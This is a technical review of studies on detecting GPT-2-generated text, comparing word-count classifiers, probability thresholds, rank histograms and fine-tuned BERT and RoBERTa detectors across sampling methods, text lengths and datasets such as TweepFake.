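OpenAI reported that detection accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher for top-k samples than for pure samples. Its table shows a gap of only 6.28 points for the 355M model, so the range should start at 6. The gap in points is much wider for the two larger models, but the ratio of errors doesn't clearly grow with model size. Pure sampling produced 3.6 times as many errors as top-k for the 124M model, 2.3 times as many for 355M, 4.1 times for 774M and 3.5 times for 1.5B.

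The table has no column for nucleus sampling, and Jawahar and colleagues appear to be mistaken in listing it among the methods that OpenAI tried with the baseline. Solaiman and colleagues say only that they expect nucleus samples to be harder to detect than top-k samples, and the nucleus results in their report come from a RoBERTa detector.

OpenAI also didn't publish separate error rates for human and machine texts. An accuracy of 92.69% could mean that the detector wrongly flags 2% of human texts and misses 12.6% of machine texts, or the reverse. Fröhling and Zubiaga's version had an AUC of 0.787 on pure samples from the 1.5B model and 0.972 on top-k samples, so it also ranks texts much better on top-k samples, regardless of the threshold.

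### Why top-k samples are easier to detect

Clark and colleagues attribute part of the gap to truncated samples having too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Top-k sampling makes such a shift likely. English has few pronouns, and GPT-2 often gives several of them a high probability, while there may be hundreds of plausible names, each with a tiny probability. Suppose the text so far is "The prize went to" and the next word has the following invented probabilities.

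| Kind of word | Candidates | Total probability, pure sampling | Candidates left at k = 40 | Total probability, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Other common words | 30 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Names | 600 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.004 |

Each name has a probability of 0.0005, so only six names make the top 40. The prize goes to a named winner 30% of the time under pure sampling, but only about 0.4% of the time under top-k sampling. Pronouns become more common under top-k because they gain part of the probability that the excluded names lose.

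The effect is much weaker in real samples, because a name often becomes one of the most likely next words once the text has mentioned it, and GPT-2 can also build rare names out of common fragments. However, a name that never appears can't be repeated, so some of the shortage remains.

A word-count classifier can probably learn the surplus of pronouns more easily than the shortage of names. Pronouns take up only a few columns, and most texts have nonzero counts in them, so half a million examples give very reliable weights. Names are spread over thousands of columns that are zero in almost every text, and logistic regression has to learn a small weight towards "human" for each name separately.

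Clark and colleagues didn't say how much of the gap the shift explains, but results from Fröhling and Zubiaga suggest it explains only part. They built a detector from measures of style rather than word counts, and tested each group of measures separately. Their syntactic group, which seems to consist mainly of the shares of nouns, pronouns and other word classes, scored 85.9% on pure samples from the 124M model and 84.5% on top-k samples, so top-k text was no easier to detect. For the 1.5B model, the scores were 73.3% and 78.0%, a gap of about 5 points, compared with 18 for OpenAI's word counts.

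If parts of speech were the main reason for the gap, part-of-speech features should also have made top-k text much easier to detect. The comparison is imperfect because Fröhling and Zubiaga used a small neural network rather than logistic regression. Still, much of the baseline's advantage on top-k text seems to come from which particular words occur, not just from their word classes. That fits the explanation Jawahar and colleagues take from Ippolito and colleagues, that top-k sampling overproduces common words in general. If so, pronouns are the clearest example of this overproduction.

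### Shorter texts

The accuracy of OpenAI's baseline rose gradually with document length. Clark and colleagues put it "about 15% lower" on documents of 500 characters (perhaps 90 words), presumably meaning percentage points. They don't say which of the eight collections this refers to. A loss of 15 points would leave nearly 78% accuracy on top-k text from the 1.5B model, which is still useful, but only 59% on pure samples from the same model, which is not far above guessing.

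It's also unclear whether OpenAI cut longer documents down to 500 characters or selected documents that were already short. Selecting them wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because a very short web page is more likely to be a menu or an error message than an article. The training method may matter too. OpenAI later found that training on texts of random length helped its RoBERTa detector with short inputs, but it reported no such experiment for a classifier based on word counts.

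### Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews

Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can fine-tune it to imitate a particular kind of text. To test how this affects detection, OpenAI ran its word-count baseline on Amazon reviews generated by its fine-tuned 1.5B model. On top-k samples, the baseline's "detection rate" fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. "Detection rate" evidently means accuracy here, since 92.7% matches the accuracy in the main table.

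Clark and colleagues attribute about half of the 22.5-point drop to length, since reviews are shorter than WebText documents. That loss of about 11 points agrees reasonably well with their other result, a loss of 15 points at 500 characters, because the human-written reviews are a little longer than that, with a median of 115 words. By this estimate, ordinary GPT-2 text of the same length as the reviews would score around 81%, and fine-tuning and the change of genre account for the remaining 11 points.

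OpenAI's test can't separate those two causes. A fine-tuned model may imitate its target more closely than the original model imitates web pages. But reviews also differ from web pages in vocabulary, so a detector trained on WebText would do worse on them even if the generator were no better. The notes' wording ("when run on samples from the finetuned GPT-2 full model") suggests that OpenAI used the original detector without retraining it. If so, the 70.2% may underestimate the accuracy a word-count detector can reach with suitable training data.

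Some evidence suggests that retraining wouldn't solve the problem. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, logistic regression on TF-IDF unigrams and bigrams scored only 54.2% in a test that paired Amazon reviews with text from the 1.5B model. The test doesn't reproduce OpenAI's set-up, and the study's scores on ordinary web text were also lower than OpenAI's, so the two figures for reviews are not directly comparable. Both still suggest that short reviews are hard to classify using word counts.

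### A threshold on total probability

OpenAI's second baseline was the simplest kind of zero-shot detector, a threshold on the total log probability that GPT-2 assigns to a text. Which side of the threshold indicates machine text depends on the sampling method. Clark and colleagues found that pure samples are less probable than human text, while top-k samples are more probable. Each very improbable token in a pure sample lowers the total sharply. Top-k samples contain only GPT-2's 40 most probable tokens at each step, whereas people often use words outside that set. A detector set up for one sampling method would therefore reverse the labels for the other. Ippolito and colleagues used a related rule that labels a text "machine" if its likelihood is closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human ones. This rule finds the right direction automatically but needs sample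 texts from the generator.

The sum of a text's log probabilities also depends on both its predictability and its length. A 100-token text with an average log probability of −3 per token has a total of −300. A 200-token text with an average of −2 has a total of −400, so it counts as less probable even though its tokens were easier to predict on average. Clark and colleagues mention sorting the per-token values into bins as a possible improvement.

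For top-k text, OpenAI reports that GPT-2 "detects itself 81.8% of the time", with little variation between model sizes. Logistic regression on word counts did much better, with at least 92.69% accuracy for every size. Larger GPT-2 models were better detectors of pure samples, but generally not of top-k text. With top-k text, the 124M model detected the 1.5B model's output as well as the 1.5B model itself did, and the 1.5B model was rather bad at detecting the 124M model's output.

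The threshold method uses only one number for each text, its total probability. Logistic regression can use hundreds of thousands of features or more, and it learned which words GPT-2 overuses from half a million labelled texts. It can therefore use differences in pronouns, for example, even when two texts have the same total probability.

#### Two figures for the same threshold

Solaiman and colleagues later reported a higher result for the probability threshold, writing that the 1.5B model can detect top-k text with 83% to 85% accuracy. It is unclear why this differs from 81.8%. The range suggests more than one test, so it may cover text from several GPT-2 sizes, while the 81.8% covers only the model's own text. That would be odd, because the 1.5B model did badly on text from the 124M model. OpenAI may instead have repeated the experiment with a better threshold or different samples. Word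 counts still did better, scoring at least 7 points above either figure.

#### The 76% after fine-tuning

Solaiman and colleagues also report that accuracy drops to 76% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. This figure is almost certainly for the probability threshold, though it could easily be mistaken for the word-count result. It directly follows their description of the threshold method, and Clark and colleagues report in their notes that the threshold scored 76.2% on fine-tuned top-k text, "a drop of 5.6%", which matches its original score of 81.8%. The corresponding figure for word counts is 70.2%.

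Keeping the two apart reveals something that OpenAI's summary doesn't mention, namely that fine-tuning reversed the order of the two methods.

| Text from the 1.5B model, top-k | Word counts | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews | 70.2% | 76.2% |

Word counts scored 11 points higher than the threshold on ordinary samples but 6 points lower on reviews. The baseline may have learned the particular words that GPT-2 overuses on web pages, many of which would not help it detect a generated product review. Top-k sampling still avoids improbable words after fine-tuning, so part of the pattern that the threshold relies on remains.

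The same notes suggest that the threshold and the word-count baseline were about equally accurate on pure samples from the largest model (1.5B). The threshold's accuracy was 63.2% on pure samples from the fine-tuned model, "a drop of 13%", which implies about 76% before fine-tuning. That is slightly above the 74.31% for word counts on pure samples from the 1.5B model. Clark and colleagues say that the threshold did worse than the word-count baseline, but this is clear only for top-k text.

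### Web pages from a known generator

OpenAI used the same algorithm and the same human texts for all eight problems, and the pure and top-k samples in each row of the main table come from the same network. Only the sampling method differs within a row, so it must cause the gap in accuracy. With 10,000 test texts per problem, gaps of 6 to 18 points are far too large to be chance.

The WebText documents closely match GPT-2's output in topic, but not all of them are articles. Fröhling and Zubiaga found that a significant share of the dataset was website menus, error messages, source code and badly formatted gibberish. They filtered these out, along with texts under 192 tokens. The filter removed 24% of the human training texts but only 14% of the top-k samples from the 1.5B model. Being short or badly formatted was therefore a weak sign of a human author in that collection, and a word-count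 classifier could have detected it through words such as "cookie" and "javascript". Filtering raised the accuracy of their style-based detector from 75.9% to 80.2% on pure samples from the 1.5B model but barely changed it on top-k samples (85.8% and 86.1%). They didn't report a filtered result for word counts.

All eight scores are for logistic regression on web pages, so they don't show whether another algorithm would have done better with the same counts. Accuracy dropped on Amazon reviews, so it may differ in other genres too.

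A more serious limitation is that each detector was trained and tested on text from the same model size and sampling method, and someone checking a suspicious text rarely knows either. Fröhling and Zubiaga also tested their style-based detector on text that didn't match its training data. A mismatch in size had a limited effect when the training texts came from the larger model. After training on top-k samples from the 1.5B model, the detector scored 90.8% on top-k samples from the 124M model, compared with 92.7% for a detector trained on the 124M model's own text.

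The detector failed when its training and test text were sampled differently. Trained on pure samples from the 1.5B model, it scored 48.9% on the same model's top-k samples. Trained on the top-k samples, it scored 38.2% on the pure ones, which is clearly worse than guessing. This can happen when a detector learns a real difference that is reversed in the new text, as it is with total probability. If top-k samples use more common words than people do, a detector may learn to treat varied vocabulary as a sign of a human author, and so mistake pure samples, which also have varied vocabulary, for human writing. The same would probably happen with word counts, but OpenAI's table doesn't test this because it only includes results where the training and test data match.

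## Word counts compared with BERT and RoBERTa on the same GPT-2 text

OpenAI's logistic regression did well on top-k samples and much worse on pure samples from the larger GPT-2 models. Results from neural detectors on the same texts suggest that this is mostly because pure samples contain plenty of clues that word counts don't capture, not because they contain few clues. In experiments published in 2019 and 2021, fine-tuned BERT beat word counts by about 20 percentage points on pure samples, but by only 9 on top-k samples.

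### How a pretrained model becomes a detector

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. It represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention makes each token's new list a weighted average of the lists for all the tokens in the text, with different weights for each token. After a few layers, the list for "bank" depends on whether the text is about rivers or money. RoBERTa has the same basic design but an improved training procedure.

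To build a detector, developers put a marker token in front of each text and feed the marker's final list of numbers into a logistic regression. They train it on labelled texts with the same cross-entropy loss that a word-count classifier uses. But this training also adjusts the millions of weights inside the network, so the features adapt to the task, while a word-count classifier's features stay fixed.

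A neural detector can use word order and context, so in principle it could pick up contradictions that word counts miss, but it's uncertain how often this happens. Ippolito and colleagues list contradictions, falsehoods and topic drift as signs of machine text. They also cite research suggesting that BERT may exploit accidental statistical differences between classes, so a high score doesn't prove that it used the meaning of the text.

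GPT-2 can itself be the starting point for a detector. It processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the classifier usually reads the last position, where the whole text is available. A recent example, rasbt's *GPT-2 Fixed-Position AI-Text Detector*, reached 96.26% validation accuracy on a newer collection of human and AI text. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 detector of the same capacity, and suggested that reading in both directions helps. Their result partly contradicts an earlier claim by the developers of GROVER, a news-writing model similar to GPT-2, that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself.

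### BERT and word counts on identical passages

Ippolito and colleagues ran the closest comparison. For each of three sampling methods, they paired 250,000 texts from the 774M model with 250,000 web texts. They discarded texts shorter than 192 BERT tokens (roughly 140 words) and cut the rest to that length. About 210,000 machine texts and 201,000 human texts remained for training, with about 8,200 texts in each test set. They primed the model with only one token of human text for each machine text.

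The word-count classifier was a logistic regression on raw counts of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, without TF-IDF or bigrams. Dropping the rare tokens didn't improve it. BERT-large was fine-tuned separately on each sampling method for 15 passes through the data, and the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was kept.

| Sampling method | Word counts, accuracy | BERT, accuracy | Word counts, AUC | BERT, AUC |
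|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Pure | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

With this many test texts, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain BERT's lead in any row. BERT made about half as many errors as classifiers based on word counts on pure and nucleus samples, and a little over half as many on top-k samples.

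Word counts do relatively well on top-k samples because top-k sampling concentrates probability on common tokens. Ippolito and colleagues report that up to 80% of the probability falls on the 500 most common tokens. Their main text treats this as a property of top-k text in general, but a figure caption ties it to the first generated token of each text. They also cite earlier work on the 124M model, in which k had to be about 1,000 before the output contained as many rare words as human writing. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 leaves more than 500 candidate tokens on average, compared with 40 for top-k. This makes it much closer to pure sampling, which is why word counts score almost the same on nucleus and pure samples.

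An experiment on GROVER also suggests that sampling methods leave traces mainly in word choice. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to identify which settings had produced a text. A linear classifier that ignored word order distinguished between nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 with 69.2% accuracy. A small transformer, which uses the same kind of attention as BERT, reached 70.2%. Random guessing would give 33.3%. Over all ten tasks, the linear classifier averaged 47.9% and the transformer 48.7%.

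None of these networks was pretrained. If word order adds so little without pretraining, BERT's 20-point lead on pure samples probably comes largely from what it learned about ordinary English during pretraining. This is only indirect evidence, because most of the tasks compared machine texts with one another.

### Why accuracy and AUC give different gaps

BERT's lead on pure samples is 20 points in accuracy and 30 in AUC. BERT has higher accuracy on nucleus samples than on pure ones but higher AUC on pure samples, so which texts are harder for it depends on the measure.

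Part of the explanation is that the two measures have different scales. Suppose that a detector's scores for each class follow a bell curve, that both curves have the same width, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, and

accuracy = Φ(d/2), AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1, accuracy is 69% and AUC is 0.76. This makes it possible to calculate the accuracy that each AUC would give with a well-placed threshold.

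| Sampling method | Word counts, predicted | Word counts, measured | BERT, predicted | BERT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 79% | 79% | 95% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 61% | 60% | 81% | 81% |
| Pure | 59% | 59% | 84% | 79% |

The formula fits word counts almost exactly. It also fits BERT on nucleus samples, but BERT's accuracy is 7 points below the formula's prediction on top-k samples and 5 points below it on pure ones. On these last two sets, BERT ranks texts better than it labels them, probably because its thresholds are badly placed. Ippolito and colleagues report that these two detectors strongly favoured one label, while the nucleus detector was balanced. With better thresholds, BERT's lead in accuracy over word counts might have been about 16 points on top-k samples and 25 on pure ones.

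### Rank histograms, total probability and human readers

The same experiment included detectors that use GPT-2's own probabilities, as well as human readers. These are their accuracies on the same task.

| Detector | Top-k | Nucleus | Pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 79% | 60% | 59% |
| GLTR-style ranks, 4 bins | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| Ranks, 50 equal bins | 69% | 54% | 54% |
| Total probability | 61% | 63% | 65% |
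| Human readers | 64% | 77% | 71% |

The 4-bin detector counts how many words in a text were GPT-2's first choice, how many ranked 2 to 5, how many ranked 6 to 100, and how many ranked lower. The tool's own display instead has cut-offs at 10, 100 and 1,000.

The rank-bin classifier's score of 52% on top-k samples is hard to believe. With k = 40, the model can only choose tokens it ranks in the top 40, and Ippolito and colleagues calculated the ranks with the same model. The last bin, which counts tokens ranked below 100th, should therefore be empty for almost every machine text. If 5% of the tokens in human writing ranked that low, only about 1 in 19,000 human passages of 192 tokens would have an empty last bin (0.95¹⁹² ≈ 0.00005). That count alone should separate the classes almost perfectly, so an error in calculating the ranks seems more likely than a weakness in the method. Total probability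 also scored much lower on top-k samples here than the 81.8% in Clark and colleagues' notes.

Ippolito and colleagues attribute the low scores of rank histograms to their human texts, which resembled GPT-2's training data. This can't be the full explanation, because Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, also used WebText as the human class, and their logistic regression on four rank counts scored 75% on a mixture of all eight GPT-2 collections. The evidence that word counts work better than rank histograms is therefore doubtful.

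The original *GLTR* experiment had the opposite result, with an AUC of 0.63 ± 0.11 for a bag of words and 0.87 ± 0.07 for rank counts. It was small, using 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. The test was also unusually hard for word counts, because in each round the classifier trained on two human and two machine sources and had to classify texts from the remaining pair. Vocabulary learned from children's books and New York Times articles is little help with scientific abstracts. Ranks carried over better because human writers in all three genres used unexpected words more often than the models did. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts.

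The human readers in the table were university students who had worked through ten examples as a group. Crowdworkers without this preparation scored around 50%. The students beat word counts on nucleus and pure samples but lost to them on top-k samples, which contain few strange words. Each of the students' scores is based on only 74 to 87 judgments of machine texts, so the difference between 77% and 71% could easily be chance. *GLTR* reports that, in a separate study with 35 students, colouring each word by its rank raised accuracy from 54.2% to 72.3%.

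### Shorter passages and less training data

*Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* repeats the comparison on passages of at most 128 BERT tokens and adds a new kind of detector. It covers three datasets: WebText with pure samples from the 124M model, Amazon reviews with pure samples from a fine-tuned 1.5B model, and news articles with nucleus samples from GROVER. The WebText dataset has 20,000 training texts per class, and the other two have 5,000 per class.

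| Detector | GPT-2 124M | Reviews, GPT-2 1.5B | News, GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF logistic regression | 68.1% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT, only the final layer trained | 77.4% | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 88.7% | 60.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT-based acceptability score | 78.8% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| Attention topology, all features | 87.7% | 61.1% | 63.6% |

The second row shows how much fine-tuning matters. With BERT's internal weights frozen, its features beat word counts by 9 points on ordinary GPT-2 text, but had no real advantage on reviews and did worse on news. With full fine-tuning, BERT beat word counts on all three datasets. The acceptability score, a single number based on how well BERT can predict each word from its context, does surprisingly well on reviews.

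The attention-topology detector is a logistic regression on features computed from BERT's attention weights. For each text, it builds a graph with tokens as points and attention weights as links. It removes links below a threshold and counts the separate pieces and loops that remain, then repeats this at higher thresholds. Other features measure the range of thresholds over which each piece or loop persists, and how closely the graph matches common patterns, such as every token attending to the one before it.

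One of these features scored 82% on its own. It depends on the strongest set of links that connects all the tokens without a loop. More of the attention lies along these links in human texts than in GPT-2's, where it is spread more evenly. The researchers conclude that structure can reveal GPT-2's text even without information about meaning. This detector, like those based on GLTR's rank counts, is not a classical classifier.

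Every detector scores below 64% on the reviews and the news, and the neural detectors' lead over word counts shrinks from 20 points to about 6. These two datasets differ from the first in genre, generator and training size, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters most. Word counts score 54.2% on 8,000 test reviews, which is a clear statistical improvement on guessing but of little practical use.

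### OpenAI's RoBERTa detector

In November 2019, OpenAI published a stronger detector with the 1.5B model. According to OpenAI's model card, the detector is a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on the 1.5B model's output. Solaiman and colleagues report that it is about 95% accurate on text from that model. OpenAI's word-count baseline had scored 74% on pure samples from the same model and 93% on top-k samples.

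OpenAI tested RoBERTa on 510-token passages, while the word-count results cover documents of all lengths. The difference in length can't explain most of RoBERTa's lead on pure samples, because its accuracy was already around 90% at 100 tokens, or about 70 words. Training on passages of random length contributed to its accuracy on short passages.

RoBERTa did worse in an outside test. Bahri and colleagues ran the published detector on a mixture of all eight GPT-2 collections, reading at most the first 512 tokens of each text, and it scored 85%. OpenAI's eight word-count detectors average 88.5% on the same collections. The comparison favors the word-count detectors, because each had trained on exactly the kind of text it was tested on, whereas a single RoBERTa had to classify text from all eight collections. Still, it shows that a simple detector can compete with a much stronger one when only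 the simple detector's training closely matches the test text.

Accounts of RoBERTa's training data conflict. Bahri and colleagues describe a mixture of pure and top-k samples, but the survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) describes pure and nucleus samples. The difference could affect the 85% figure, because neural detectors are very sensitive to the sampling methods in their training data.

### Transfer between sampling methods

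Ippolito and colleagues tested each BERT detector on the other sampling methods as well. The table gives accuracies on 192-token texts.

| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Pure | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mixture | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The matched scores differ by up to 3 points from those in the main comparison, and the paper's prose gives the lowest figure as 42.5% instead of 43.8%, but neither discrepancy changes the pattern.

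An accuracy of 43.8% is worse than labelling every text "human", which would give 50%. The paper also reports the average probability of "machine" that each detector assigned, S. If the probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, S is roughly the share of texts labelled "machine". On a balanced test with accuracy A, the share of machine texts caught is then A + S − ½, and the false positive rate is S − A + ½. For the top-k detector on pure samples, A is 0.438 and S is 0.145, so it caught about 8% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about 21% of the human ones.

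| Trained on | Human texts flagged | Top-k caught | Nucleus caught | Pure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 21% | about 100% | 35% | 8% |
| Nucleus | 20% | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| Pure | 7–10% | 5% | 36% | 70% |

The human texts are the same in all three tests, so a detector's false positive rate should stay the same too. For the top-k and nucleus detectors it does, to within a point, which suggests that the estimates are sound. (They contradict one figure caption in the paper, which says that the top-k detector mostly mistakes machine text for human text.)

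The style-based detector showed the same reversal after training on top-k samples. Detectors trained this way rate pure samples as more human-like than human writing.

OpenAI's RoBERTa has the same weakness, but Solaiman and colleagues found a way to avoid it. The ranges below cover test texts from all four GPT-2 sizes.

| Trained on text from the 1.5B model | Tested on pure | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
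|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k samples | 50.0–50.5% | 99.1–99.3% | 63.2–73.5% |
| Nucleus samples | 94.4–96.7% | 96.4–97.1% | 96.0–96.9% |

The first detector scores 99.1% on top-k samples but about 50% on pure samples, which is no better than guessing. To score 99.1%, it must flag fewer than 2% of human texts, so the 50% score means it misses nearly all pure samples. Training on nucleus samples lowers the score on top-k samples by 2 to 3 points and raises it on pure samples by about 45.

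Training on nucleus samples worked in both studies, but much better in OpenAI's. This is probably partly because OpenAI drew p at random between 0.8 and 1.0 for each text, while Ippolito and colleagues kept it at 0.96. OpenAI's training texts therefore ranged from heavily truncated samples to almost untruncated ones. The longer passages given to RoBERTa must also have helped.

A change in model size hurts detectors' accuracy less than a change in sampling method. Detectors trained on text from larger GPT-2 models did well on text from smaller ones, but the reverse transfer was worse. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* covers this harder direction, training detectors on text from the 124M model and testing them on text from the three larger ones. The topological features lost the least accuracy in that test. None of these studies reports how word counts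 transfer between sampling methods.

Solaiman and colleagues found nucleus samples the hardest to classify, but *DetectGPT* (2023), which presents a later zero-shot method, reports that both top-k and nucleus sampling made detection easier on average than pure sampling. Its detectors rely on the probabilities of the generated words, which top-k and nucleus sampling raise on average.

### Why word counts score 88% in one study and 68% in another

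Clark and colleagues report 88.3% accuracy for TF-IDF logistic regression on pure samples from the 124M model. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* reports 68.1% for the same algorithm and kinds of features, on texts from the same public dataset. There is a similar gap for the 774M model, where Ippolito and colleagues report 59% and OpenAI reports 77.2%.

| | 88.3% result | 68.1% result | 59% result |
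|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 size | 124M | 124M | 774M |
| Text length | whole documents | at most 128 tokens | exactly 192 tokens |
| Training texts per class | 250,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 or more |
| Features | TF-IDF, single words and pairs | TF-IDF, single words and pairs | raw counts of single tokens |
| Priming | none | none | one token |

Length is the best-supported cause. Clark and colleagues found accuracy was about 15 points lower on 500-character documents, and 128 tokens is only slightly longer. Subtracting 15 points from 88.3% gives about 73%.

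The bell-curve formula leads to a similar estimate. An accuracy of 88.3% corresponds to d = 2.38. The texts in the second study averaged roughly 550 tokens before truncation, and d should shrink in proportion to the square root of length if every token is equally informative and independent. Cutting the texts to 128 tokens would therefore reduce d to about 1.15, which gives an accuracy of 72%. Length would then explain about 15 or 16 of the 20 missing points. Neither estimate comes from a direct test, which would require training the same word-count classifier on both full and shortened texts. Ippolito and colleagues ran such a test for BERT and found that its accuracy on unprimed pure and nucleus samples rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens.

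The smaller training set probably accounts for some of the remaining 4 or 5 points, but neither study tested this by varying the amount of training data for word counts. Pure sampling makes a small training set more of a handicap because it produces so many rare words. In the second study's GPT-2 dataset, the machine texts contained 532,000 different words and the human texts 220,000. Many of the machine's words must occur only once, so they don't help classify other texts. OpenAI's more thorough search for good settings may also have helped its baseline.

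GPT-2 generated both sets of samples without a prompt, so priming can't explain the difference between 88% and 68%. Priming did affect Ippolito and colleagues' top-k results. Without it, BERT could classify two-token top-k texts with about 90% accuracy, because their first tokens came from a limited range. Starting each text with one human token reduced this to about 65%, and still lowered BERT's accuracy by 6 points at 192 tokens. Priming may therefore explain part of the gap between their 79% for word counts on top-k samples and OpenAI's 94.4%, though they don't report an unprimed score for word counts. Priming had much less effect on pure samples.

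The 59% result came from a training set nearly as large as OpenAI's, so word counts can lose 18 points on pure samples from the 774M model even without a small training set. If the original documents were again about 550 tokens long, shortening them to 192 tokens would lower OpenAI's 77.2% to about 67%. The other 8 points may come from leaving out bigrams and TF-IDF, or from removing the short web pages, some of which are easy to recognise as human.

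## Logistic regression, SVMs, random forests, naive Bayes and ensembles compared

Nearly all the word-count scores on GPT-2 text so far came from logistic regression, so another algorithm might have done better on the same texts. In a few studies that compared several algorithms, SVMs usually scored slightly higher than logistic regression, and random forests scored lower than both when the features were word counts. These gaps are mostly small compared with the differences in scores between kinds of text.

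### Tweets by bots and the people they imitate

Fagni and colleagues searched Twitter and GitHub for accounts that openly posted machine-generated text, and kept 23 bots that imitated particular people. Their dataset, TweepFake, has 25,572 tweets, half from the bots and half from the 17 human accounts they imitated. All of its machine-generated text had been posted on Twitter, whereas most detection studies generate their own.

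| Generator | Bot tweets |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,711 |
| Recurrent neural networks | 4,107 |
| Markov chains, alone or with a recurrent network | 3,265 |
| Other or unknown | 1,703 |

Recurrent networks are an older kind of neural network that carries information forward from one token to the next. A Markov chain is simpler and picks each word from those that followed the current word in its training text. Only 29% of the bot tweets come from GPT-2, so a detector's overall score mostly reflects how well it recognises other generators. The dataset also doesn't record which size of GPT-2 a bot used or how it sampled.

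For the word-count classifiers, Fagni and colleagues removed hashtags, replaced links and user names with fixed markers, and kept emoticons as tokens. They then selected the 25,000 most frequent tokens and weighted them with TF-IDF. They used a validation set to choose C for logistic regression; the kernel, C and gamma for the SVM; and the number and shape of the trees for the random forest.

| Detector | Accuracy | Human precision | Human recall | Bot precision | Bot recall |
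|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, TF-IDF | 81.1% | 85.1% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 86.9% |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 80.4% | 84.1% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 85.9% |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 77.2% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Character network | 85.1% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 81.5% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 90.5% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.7% |

The RoBERTa row comes from an August 2020 draft. Fagni and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.6% for RoBERTa in the article they published in May 2021.

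The test set has about 2,560 tweets, so the SVM's lead over logistic regression is about 18 tweets, which could easily be chance. The random forest trails logistic regression by about 80 tweets.

The classifiers also differ in the kinds of errors they make, which accuracy does not show. The SVM and logistic regression wrongly flag about 25% of human tweets and miss 13% to 14% of bot tweets. The random forest flags only 20% of human tweets but misses 25% of bot tweets. For someone who cared mainly about avoiding false accusations, raising the SVM's threshold would be better than switching to the forest. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier to relate accuracy to AUC, the best threshold for each classifier would give accuracies of about 82% for the SVM, 81% for logistic regression and 77% for the forest, leaving their ranking unchanged.

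#### Why the forest fell behind

The same study can be used to check whether sparse counts are what hold random forests back. Fagni and colleagues also gave the three algorithms a frozen BERT model's representation of each tweet, which is a list of a few hundred numbers, nearly all nonzero.

| Features | SVM | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 81.1% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
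| BERT representation | 84.2% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Gain in points | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 |

The forest gained much more than the other two and nearly caught up. This is what one would expect if its problem was the 25,000 mostly empty columns, not anything about tweets. (A classifier that uses BERT's features isn't a classical one, but the comparison still says something about the algorithms.)

The character network in the larger table reads a tweet as a sequence of characters and had no pretraining, yet it beat the best word-count classifier by 4 points. So some of the evidence that word counts don't capture in tweets must be available without prior knowledge of English. It may lie in spelling, punctuation and short-range order, and some may have been in the hashtags that the word-count pipeline removed.

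### GPT-2 tweets alone

Fagni and colleagues broke down the results on the test set's 1,280 bot tweets by generator. GPT-2 wrote 384 of them, recurrent networks 412 and other generators 484. Of the three groups of bot tweets, every method was least accurate on GPT-2's. RoBERTa detected all the tweets from recurrent networks and 95% of those from other generators, but only 74% of those from GPT-2.

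For classifiers using word counts, the overall figures can be used to calculate the minimum share of GPT-2 tweets caught. The SVM missed 13.1% of the bot tweets, or about 168. Even if GPT-2 wrote all of those, the SVM caught at least 56% of the GPT-2 tweets. The same calculation gives at least 53% for logistic regression. The true figures are probably higher, because some of the missed tweets must have come from other bots. If the SVM missed 3% of the recurrent networks' tweets and 8% of the mixed group, it caught about 69% of GPT-2's. The calculation gives no useful minimum for the random forest, the only method that also did badly on the cruder generators.

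Frej, Kamiński and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the dataset in *Deepfake Tweets Automatic Detection*, using both TF-IDF and BERT features. They added LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs that apply boosting to decision trees. All the SVMs, boosted trees and logistic regressions in their list of best models use BERT features. The lowest accuracy on the list is 83.9%, so boosted trees on TF-IDF presumably did no better than that.

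| Detector | Accuracy, all tweets | GPT-2 tweets caught | Human tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, from the original study | 89.6% | 74.0% | 11.0% |
| SVM, BERT features | 87.6% | 69.3% | 12.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 83.1% | 18.7% |
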